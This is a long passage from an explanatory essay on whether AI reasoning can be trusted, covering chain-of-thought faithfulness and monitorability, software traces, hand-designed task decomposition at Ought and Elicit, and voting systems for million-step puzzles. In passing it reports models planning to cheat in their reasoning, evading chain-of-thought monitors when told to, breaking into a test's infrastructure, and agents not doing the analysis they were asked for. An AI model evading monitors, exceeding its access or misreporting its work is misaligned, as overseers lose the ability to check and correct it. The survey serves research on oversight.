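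Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nothing has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for it on standard test questions. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. A model might agree that Eliot was born before Melville, agree in a separate run that Melville was born before Eliot, and offer a plausible argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model leaned towards "yes" before producing either. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

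### Why hard tasks may leave a better record

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, since the model only has to copy a letter. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that harder tasks are different. It distinguishes a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to, and objects that the usual tests of faithfulness do not separate the two and mostly use simple questions.

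Models need to write out long calculations because nearly all leading ones are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. In a network of 60 layers where each layer can carry out one step, a calculation of 50 steps, each dependent on the one before, could fit into a single pass. A calculation of 600 such steps would take ten passes, so the model would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

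A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore leave something in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read it, because models learn to use words from human writing, but the architecture does not guarantee that the text will be readable or contain everything relevant. A model might write out a long calculation without mentioning why it chose that method. Some harmful actions may also take little reasoning. Developers are also experimenting with architectures that carry long reasoning in numbers instead of words.

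Korbak and colleagues also see an advantage in training that doesn't score the reasoning, although Chen's results seem to count against it. Such training doesn't push a model to make its reasoning look good, so the chain of thought may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Researchers have found models writing in their reasoning that they were about to cheat on a task.

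### From faithfulness to monitorability

For many purposes a reader needs only monitorability, which is weaker than faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Guan and colleagues illustrate the difference with long multiplication. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may leave that step out, which makes its text incomplete and so not fully faithful, but a reader who also knows this can still follow the working.

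*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear text. The hint experiments mostly detect missing information.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output. Leading models of the time scored high on difficult tests. But high scores don't establish that the reasoning is faithful, because a clear and complete argument could score well on both measures even if the model wrote it to justify an answer it had settled on for another reason.

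More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often the model leaves out such information in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and concluded that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

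Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI published tests of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the most that any previously tested model had managed was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and found that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

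The time a person needs for a problem is an imperfect guide to the number of dependent steps, since a model that recognizes the type of problem may solve it quickly. Even so, the results weaken the argument from necessity for a large class of everyday questions. A model that can do mathematics that takes a person 40 minutes without notes doesn't need to write anything down to get from *Don Quixote* to the Manzanares, and anything it does write is out of habit. The argument still holds for longer work. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI considers monitoring useful where a task requires extended reasoning. It also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content on request, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

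AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who like Korbak co-wrote the 2025 position paper, warned that "confused reporting" could set off a race towards unmonitorable models, according to TNW (2026).

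The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved it, whether or not it had already degraded, and also improved faithfulness. Korbak and colleagues had cautioned, however, that acting directly on the chain of thought during training might make it a worse guide to how a model decides, and OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure of that kind. It is still unknown whether the reported gains last through further training.

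### What a software trace adds

The harness writes the software trace, so the trace's accuracy does not depend on the model's account of itself. If a model writes that it confirmed Eliot's birthday in a biographical dictionary, the trace shows whether it opened one. The trace can also show that the model skipped a required check, even when its answer was correct. People can also detect a model's actions without reading its reasoning. During one cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure. AISI learned of this through a security alert.

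Within a single call, though, the trace records only the input and output. Suppose the fixed pipeline for Eliot and Melville gives the wrong name, and the trace shows that the model returned 1809 as Eliot's year of birth from an article that gives 1819. The trace shows that the error occurred in that call, not in the search or the comparison. It does not show whether the model misread the article or ignored it and relied on a faulty memory. A chain of thought might show which of these happened, if the model wrote one and it is faithful.

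Splitting a task into smaller calls leaves less unexplained inside each call. It may also improve the written reasoning. Young cites work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which models gave more faithful explanations when they broke questions into sub-questions. Lyu and colleagues, whom Young also cites, had a model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then ran. For the two novelists, the program would contain two dates and compare them. Anyone could verify how the answer followed from the program, but not why the model put those dates in it. The method works only for questions that can be expressed as a program.

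Traces can also help test whether part of the input changed an answer. In the hint experiments, the evidence that the professor's opinion changed the answer comes from comparing runs with and without that opinion, because neither the chain of thought nor the trace of the hinted run proves it. If a harness stores the full input of every call, an investigator can make the same comparison in a real case by removing one passage, running the call many times with and without it, and comparing the answers. This requires extra calls and can test only the influences that the investigator thinks to remove.

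## Science questions answered by steps that people design

Splitting a task into smaller calls makes errors easier to find, but somebody has to decide where to split it. Researchers at Ought, a nonprofit lab, did this by hand for questions about scientific papers, drawing on their own knowledge of how to read one. They were working on Elicit, a research assistant for searching and summarizing academic literature. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe their method as a cycle:

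1. Write the simplest program that splits the task into steps a language model can do.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already prepared correct answers.
3. Score the results against those answers.
4. Where an answer is wrong, read the trace to find the step that failed.
5. Improve that step, for instance by splitting it further or giving it more context, and run the program again.

The developers stop when the program performs well enough or when they run out of time or computing budget. They built ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, to read the traces. It records the inputs and outputs of every function call and displays the calls as an expandable tree.

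### One task through the cycle

A randomized controlled trial randomly assigns participants to groups called arms. One arm often gets a placebo, an imitation of the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants cannot tell which arm they are in. To judge how far to trust a trial, readers will want to know whether it used a placebo and what the placebo was.

Ought's first program had two steps. A small ranking model picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph. In 71% of 48 trials, the program was right about whether there was a placebo. It described the placebo correctly in 25% of the 20 trials where Ought tested this.

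In all 14 errors on the first question, the program missed a placebo, and the traces show that the ranking step was at fault. In ten cases the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in others it mentioned one only in passing. For a trial of vitamin C, the ranking model chose a paragraph comparing results in the two groups, but the paper described the placebo (dextrose in water) elsewhere.

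The developers then considered how they themselves find a placebo when reading a paper. Papers usually list the trial's arms clearly, with further evidence scattered through the text, so the new program looked for a placebo in two ways. A trial of the antibiotic azithromycin illustrates both.

On the first route, the model identified the arms as azithromycin and placebo, described each, and concluded that one looked like a placebo. The next question was whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model answered yes, although the two bottles had identical labels, according to the paper. A fixed rule changed that answer to "unclear".

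On the second route, the model read each paragraph separately and judged whether it indicated a placebo. It answered yes for the paragraph about the identical bottles. Code combined the answers from all the paragraphs, then combined the results of the two routes by letting a clear answer override an unclear one. The program correctly concluded that the trial had used a placebo.

The new program classified 98% of the trials correctly. But the traces showed, as the score alone could not, that nearly all the improvement came from the second route. Whenever the first route found a likely placebo, it also found that participants might be able to identify their arm, and so returned "unclear".

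Reppert and colleagues also wrote a few keyword rules, such as answering no if the paper contains "open-label" and otherwise yes if it contains "placebo". These rules scored 94% on this yes-or-no question without a language model. They scored only 10% at describing the placebo, compared with 65% for the new program.

### Accuracy before and after

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each task, on papers that the developers had set aside for testing.

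| Task | Answers tested | First program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Which experiments a paper reports | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Which arms each experiment had | 50 | 55 | 86 |
| How well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

Some of these samples are small, and the rise from 25% to 65% amounts to eight more correct descriptions. The first program was also a weak baseline because it answered from a single paragraph. Putting as much of the paper as possible into one prompt did little better on the placebo tasks (69% and 30%), but text-davinci-002 could handle only about 4,000 tokens, less than many papers contain. The results therefore don't establish that hand-designed steps would help a model that can process the whole paper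 at once.

More steps did not always help. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding a step that discarded unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54%, and so did adding a step that filled in missing context. Showing the model examples of good answers brought it to 70%. By then, the program missed information in the paper in 18 cases, down from 51, but it gave an answer that the paper did not contain in 12 cases, up from 6.

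### Judging steps when nobody can check the answer

Accuracy was not Ought's main reason for working this way. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes from supervising process. Outcome supervision adjusts a system according to how well its results score, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Process supervision judges whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

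Ought applies the same reasoning to someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. A sound process would find studies and check whether each was a randomized trial, had participants similar to this person and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that failed and summarize the rest. The person may never learn whether the advice was right, but a reader can check each judgement.

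Ought sees two advantages in having people design the steps. It makes AI useful for questions whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over decades. It also makes a system less likely to exploit flaws in a scoring method, because nobody is training it to maximize a final score.

Designed steps can also show whether the written reasoning affected the answer, which is in doubt with chains of thought. The last step of the placebo program receives only the answers from the two routes, so its conclusion has to depend on them. Reppert and colleagues point out that this holds only if the later step can't solve the task directly from other information.

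Their case studies did not test the central claim, however, because the developers always had the correct answers. They used wrong final answers to decide which traces to open. In the azithromycin run, the step about the bottles was wrong but the final answer was right, so a developer who opened only failed runs would have missed the error. Without an answer key, a supervisor would have to recognize a bad step by reading it.

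An earlier experiment by Ought (2020) suggests that this is hard. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about each, with supporting subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without having read the review, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

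The best settings for combining the judges' estimates classified 69% of 49 arguments correctly, compared with about half for guessing. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims never linked the excitement to the politics, and the judges did not notice the gap.

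Models that score reasoning steps could replace human judges, but Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that the scores were unreliable when reasoning models produced the steps.

A theoretical result also weakens the case for process supervision as a training method where outcomes can be scored. Training on outcomes may be statistically equivalent to training on steps, according to a research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. If so, developers have little reason to pay people to label every step. The result does not apply to the iron supplements example, where there may be no outcome to score.

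### What designing by hand costs

Designers also have to anticipate the kinds of papers the program will process. In the simplified placebo program that Reppert and colleagues print, the second route returns "no" if even one paragraph indicates that there was no placebo. Some papers report several trials, only some of which used a placebo, so a paragraph about one trial could produce the wrong answer for another unless the question specifies the trial.

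Preparing the correct answers took considerable work. Two hired workers wrote answers independently, and a member of Ought's staff settled on a final version, usually after substantial changes. A new kind of question needs new correct answers and perhaps new steps. Running the program can also be expensive, since the placebo program queries the model about every paragraph.

Some of the effort carries over. The last row of the table comes from applying the method developed for medical trials to papers on language processing, with new examples but no new steps. That method was a general way to select paragraphs and answer questions from them, but the placebo program's questions about trial arms would be no use for such papers. Elicit at the time offered about 20 prepared questions but also let users type their own, and nobody could design steps for each of those.

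Ought had conceded that training a whole system on its results could almost always improve any single measure, but that it made the separate steps harder to interpret. Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually take over most of the design work.

This has partly happened. Ought (2023) announced in September that Elicit had become a separate company, with most of Ought's staff, and that Ought would do little for the next few years. Two of Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, describe how it has developed since then in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Elicit used to follow a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting data and writing. Now a model writes a sequence for each request in a small programming language that the company designed, and software runs it. People design the individual steps,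 such as screening a paper, and the model arranges them.

If the model's program includes a step to screen 10,000 papers, the software screens all of them. Stuhlmüller contrasts this with general-purpose agents that Elicit asked to analyse about 100 papers on the risks of a cancer drug. When questioned, the agents reported that they had not done so. The software ensures that each step runs, but not that its result is right. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that how much to check outputs and how much to check the process is still an open question.

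Elicit reports 96% accuracy in extracting a study's methods, participants and interventions. An independent test, *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025), found that Elicit got 81.4% of data points right and human reviewers 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test covered 602 data points from 43 studies on psychological factors in skin conditions.

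People now also contribute expertise by writing guidance that a model uses to criticize answers. *BioDecisionBench*, from Elicit, has 40 tasks based on reasoning failures in the life sciences. Elicit's agent drafts an answer, a second model criticizes it using guidance on common errors in drug development, and the first model revises it. The agent scored 76.6%, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7% and 66.3%, not necessarily in that order. In preliminary tests without the criticism, the agent had no lead. Elicit wrote both the guidance and the marking scheme, so the advantage may partly reflect overlap between them.

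### Editing a graph during the conversation

Ought's developers designed their steps once, for use on many papers. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users revise a graph while they work with a model on a plan, such as a trip or a fitness routine. The system builds the graph from preferences, constraints, beliefs and facts in the user's messages, with arrows showing which of them enable, restrict or determine others. The graph represents the system's understanding of the user's reasoning, not the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues contrast it with NeuroSync, which displays a model's interpretation of a coding task.

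In the paper's example, Emma wants a weekend in nature with her family, and the system infers that camping would suit them. When she mentions her husband's back pain, it detects a conflict and asks whether to keep the camping trip with a better mattress or switch to a hotel. She chooses the hotel, and the graph gains an arrow from the back injury to the accommodation. Later, when rain is forecast, the system proposes indoor activities. Emma deletes one, an aquarium that is too far away, and approves the rest.

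The software makes small changes to the graph automatically but needs the user's approval for larger ones. The model's suggestions stay in a separate draft of the plan until the user confirms them.

| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's programs | Developers, beforehand | Developers, by setting how paragraphs are chosen | Developers, by fixed rules | Developers, after the last step |
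| Elicit's later agent | Model, by writing a program that software runs | Model, through that program | Model, in the program's steps | Software, when the program ends |
| Ordinary chat | User, message by message | User, plus the software's searches | User | User |
| CogInstrument | User, prompted by the software's questions | User, through messages and the graph | User, except for small changes to the graph | User |

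Twelve people aged 21 to 28, all experienced users of language models, tried both CogInstrument and an ordinary chat interface running the same model, GPT-5.3. They used each system for two ten-minute planning tasks, during which a researcher introduced three conflicting constraints. Half planned trips in the chat and personal routines in CogInstrument, and the other half did the reverse.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated trust and control an average of 5.71 with CogInstrument and 3.25 with the chat. They also rated CogInstrument higher on the other five qualities, including how well it helped them express and revise their reasoning. They reported more mental effort with CogInstrument, but overall workload and general usability did not differ significantly.

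Wang and colleagues wrote the questionnaire for this study, and several items describe what the graph was built to do. One item covers whether users could see the dependencies among their ideas, and a chat without a graph was likely to score poorly on it. Novelty may also have raised the ratings. The study did not measure the quality of the plans or how accurately the graph captured what people had said, so it provides no evidence that users got better answers.

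The gain in trust may be partly misplaced. One participant said of the model that the graph let you "clearly see what its decisions are based on". The graph is assembled from the user's own statements, so it can help a user check whether a reply fits their priorities, but it does not show how the model arrived at that reply.

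## Puzzles with up to a million steps

Ought could score its programs only on papers for which people had prepared the answers. In a puzzle with fixed rules, a short script can check every step, and experimenters can make the task as long as they like. Puzzles therefore suit the narrow question of whether a model that has the right method can apply it thousands of times without a mistake.

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

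### Writing out every move

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi and checked each move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with 5 disks. Reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero with more. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have trouble carrying out exact steps, even when they don't have to work the steps out.

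Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the experiment measured whether models would write out very long answers. Lawsen cited a model that stopped partway through a list and wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at 10 tokens a move. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua program that prints this solution. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable rates.

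Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first mistakes came long before any token limit. They had deliberately ruled out programs, because a program would not show whether a model can carry out the steps itself. But they did drop puzzles with more than 12 disks and some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, as Lawsen had pointed out.

Later evidence supports each side for different models. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) ran six models on puzzles with up to 12 disks. They separated failures in which the model gave up, writing that the task was too long for its limits, from those in which it tried and got the moves wrong. Giving up accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in the Apple study, but only 11% of those of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

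Persistence alone doesn't fix the problem, though. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on solutions that contained no talk of giving up. On 7-disk puzzles, the detected rate of such talk fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

Stronger models raise the limit but don't remove it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, one of them Towers of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, whose limits may be much higher. But none of the models Utsho and colleagues tested could have listed the moves for 20-disk Towers of Hanoi in one call, because the list would take about 10 million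 tokens and the largest context window held about 1 million.

### How small errors add up

Long solutions fail even when a model rarely makes a mistake. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, all s moves are right with probability pˢ.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | Perfect run at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
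| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically never | Practically never |

An even chance of a perfect run with 20 disks would require an error rate of about 1 in 1.5 million.

Within a single response, the independence assumption is too simple. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a formula of this kind fits real error rates poorly, and they argue that errors in one output are correlated. In their account, small inaccuracies in how the model weighs earlier tokens build up with the length of the task until the model produces a wrong token, so accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. The Apple study found a similar pattern, but this explanation does not require reasoning itself to collapse. Their formula matched results from Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on most of eight kinds of task and failed completely on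 one.

### One move per call

A team mainly from Cognizant AI Lab accepted that models make errors and built software to correct them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, call their system MAKER. For each move, it does the following:

1. Code gives the model the current position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model replies with a move and the position that results.
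2. Code discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. Code counts identical replies as votes and keeps asking until one reply leads every other by k votes.
4. Code records the winning move and passes the new position to the next call, along with that move. Nothing else carries over.

If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the rule is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the rule is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

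Meyerson and colleagues discard suspect replies because they found that once a model starts badly, it tends to continue badly. In one long reply, the model treated a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves instead of one, and it went over the same position repeatedly until it ran out of tokens. Roughly 1 in 10 replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 shorter ones.

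### The chance of a perfect run

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that every wrong vote names the same wrong move. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w

Now swap every vote. The wrong move wins by k instead, and the probability of that sequence is

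(1−p)^(w+k) × p^w

Dividing one by the other shows that the right outcome is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of w. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds between the total chance that the right move wins and the total chance that the wrong one does. These two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

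A perfect run needs the right move to win at all s steps. If the steps are independent, the chance is

P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that votes are independent, and that p is above 0.5. It also assumes that all wrong votes agree, which is pessimistic because wrong votes scattered over several moves are easier to outvote.

With p = 0.99, the fraction (1−p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle:

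| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in the run | Perfect run | Expected votes, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically never | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | Practically never | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.3 |

Increasing the lead from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes and makes a process that would probably fail almost certain to succeed.

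The last column comes from how quickly a lead builds up. A right vote adds 1 to it and a wrong vote subtracts 1, so each vote adds 2p − 1 on average, and a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. To keep the chance of a perfect run at some target t, the expected number of wrong steps, s × ((1−p)/p)^k, has to stay near −ln t. Solving for k gives

k ≈ ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p/(1−p))

The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of s. Each of the s steps needs a number of votes proportional to k, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s. At p = 0.99, a run 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. The votes on each move can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to s.

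The result depends on small steps. If each call produced m moves and the votes had to match on all of them, the cost per move would rise by a factor of roughly 1/p^(m−1), because long answers rarely agree exactly. This factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000 when p = 0.99.

### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates for several models on a sample of moves. The rates hardly changed as they added disks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest mistakes per move, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. In two passes over 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were close to independent.

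They set the required lead at 3, aiming for at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. According to the formula, this lead is enough if the model gets fewer than about 1 move in 270 wrong. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first three rounds of voting settled the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided shrank steadily after that.

One move took 18 rounds of voting. The model often read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and proposed putting disk 13 on that peg. The correct move eventually won, but such a long delay would be very unlikely if every move had the same small error rate. Some moves were much harder for this model than others, for no obvious reason. More moves also started with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent. Strictly discarding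 suspect replies reduced the number of these moves, though it barely changed average accuracy.

### What people and ordinary code supplied

In MAKER, people supplied the rule for solving the puzzle, decided that one move would count as one step, and specified what information each call would receive, so the model never had to work out a solution method. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only execution, which means following a strategy, and not insight, which means finding one. As a first attempt at automating insight, they built a version in which models also split the task and vote on how to split it. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. But multiplication has a well-known method of splitting, so this is weak evidence about tasks where nobody knows what the steps should be.

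Ordinary code also solves Towers of Hanoi, and Lawsen's models wrote a suitable program in under 5,000 tokens. MAKER needed at least three replies for each move. One of the shortest replies that Meyerson and colleagues print has 256 tokens, and at that length the run would produce about 800 million tokens of output. Code could also have caught illegal moves during the run. A one-line check would have rejected moving disk 13 onto disk 2, which breaks the puzzle's rules, but MAKER's code checked only the format of a reply and whether it listed every disk once.

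Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle as a testbed and did not need its solution. That is reasonable, but few other tasks have the features that make it a good testbed. They could estimate p easily because they already had the correct answer to every move, and they could count votes because two correct replies are identical. Two good summaries of a clinical trial would differ in wording, so another model would have to judge whether they agree, and that model could also be wrong. The experiment does show that software can make a long chain of unreliable calls reliable when the steps are small, checkable and about equally easy. This benefit differs from the one at issue in multi-agent question answering, where splitting a question among calls rarely helped once token budgets were equal.

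### When the votes settle on a mistake

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested systems that make one move per call on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle whose steps vary in difficulty. The puzzle starts with a row of n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers, and the aim is to swap the two groups. A checker can move forward into the empty cell by sliding or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers a side, far fewer than a million. As in MAKER, the prompt contains the strategy.

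Asking the model for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution or letting it make as many moves as it could before restarting from the new position. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, where restarting worked better. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on each move. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

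The difficulty is mostly in writing out the new row correctly, since the model usually picks the right move. When a red checker joins a long block of red checkers, o4-mini tends to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tends to add an extra blue checker to a long blue block. Disks are numbered, so it is easier to avoid leaving one out.

More votes cannot fix such a step if the wrong votes agree. With p = 0.4, (1−p)/p is 1.5, so the voting formula gives the right answer a 1/(1 + 1.5³), or 23%, chance of winning when the required lead is 3. When the required lead is 10, the chance is less than 2%. For any p below 0.5, requiring a larger lead makes the model's most common mistake more likely to win. The right answer could still come out ahead if the wrong votes were spread over many different answers, but on these steps the model tends to repeat the same error.

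A good average can hide the problem. When accuracy varies, the chance of a perfect run is the product of the separate chances for each step:

P(perfect run) = product over all steps i of 1 / (1 + ((1−pᵢ)/pᵢ)^k)

In a puzzle of 195 moves, a model might be right 99.9% of the time on 192 moves and 40% of the time on the other three, for an average accuracy of 99%. If every move had that average accuracy, requiring a lead of 3 votes would give a perfect run more than 99.9% of the time. With the three hard moves, the chance of a perfect run is about 1% (0.23³), and raising the required lead to 4 votes cuts it to less than 0.5%.

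Extreme decomposition also removes the means of recovering from an error. Each call receives only the latest position and assumes it is correct. Once the vote selects a row with a missing checker, later calls have no earlier row to compare it with, and no legal move can bring the checker back. A model that worked through several moves in one response might notice that the row had become shorter.

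### Looking several moves ahead

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) restores some of that context, but only where the model seems to need it. Code first collects several independent predictions of the next move and the resulting position, as many as there are checkers on each side. If the predictions all match, the code accepts them. If they differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. The code discards any forecast that contradicts a move already accepted. Each remaining forecast counts as one vote on the disputed move, and the code requests more forecasts until one answer leads by 3 votes.

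Forecasts help partly because an error can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise its answer. Starting the forecast earlier also helped on the hardest move for GPT-5.2 with 15 checkers a side. Forecasts got that move right 50% of the time when they began at the move itself, 74% when they began one move earlier, and 100% when they began two moves earlier.

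The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. At p = 0.5, voting picks the right answer half the time, however large the required lead. The forecasts made one move earlier were also right about their first move 74% of the time. If the same forecasts were right about both moves, discarding those that contradict the accepted move would leave almost only correct ones. Half the votes would then be right half the time and the other half nearly always, so p would average about 0.75. Requiring a lead of 3 would then pick the right answer about 96% of the time.

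The table gives the percentage of Checkers Jumping puzzles that o4-mini solved, and the tokens it used per attempt at the largest size.

| Method | 11 a side | 12 a side | 13 a side | Tokens at 13 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 million |
| One move per call, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 | 7.0 million |

Pushkin and Abbé used GPT-5.2 to solve every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17. Combining forecasts from different starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini solved no puzzles with 13 checkers a side, compared with 28% without the look ahead beyond the disputed move.

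LEAD can also miss errors, because it looks ahead only when the first predictions disagree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 predictions will all agree on it about one time in six, and the software will accept the mistake without checking further. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem with GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side and raised the number of first predictions to 70, which reduces the chance of such an agreement to less than one in a thousand. Each attempt then took 43.5 million tokens for 323 moves.

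In MAKER and LEAD, the software has most of the control because it gives the model one step at a time, as it does when enforcing a business procedure. In the other three arrangements in the table, the model makes most of the decisions, even where code restarts it from the latest position.

| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
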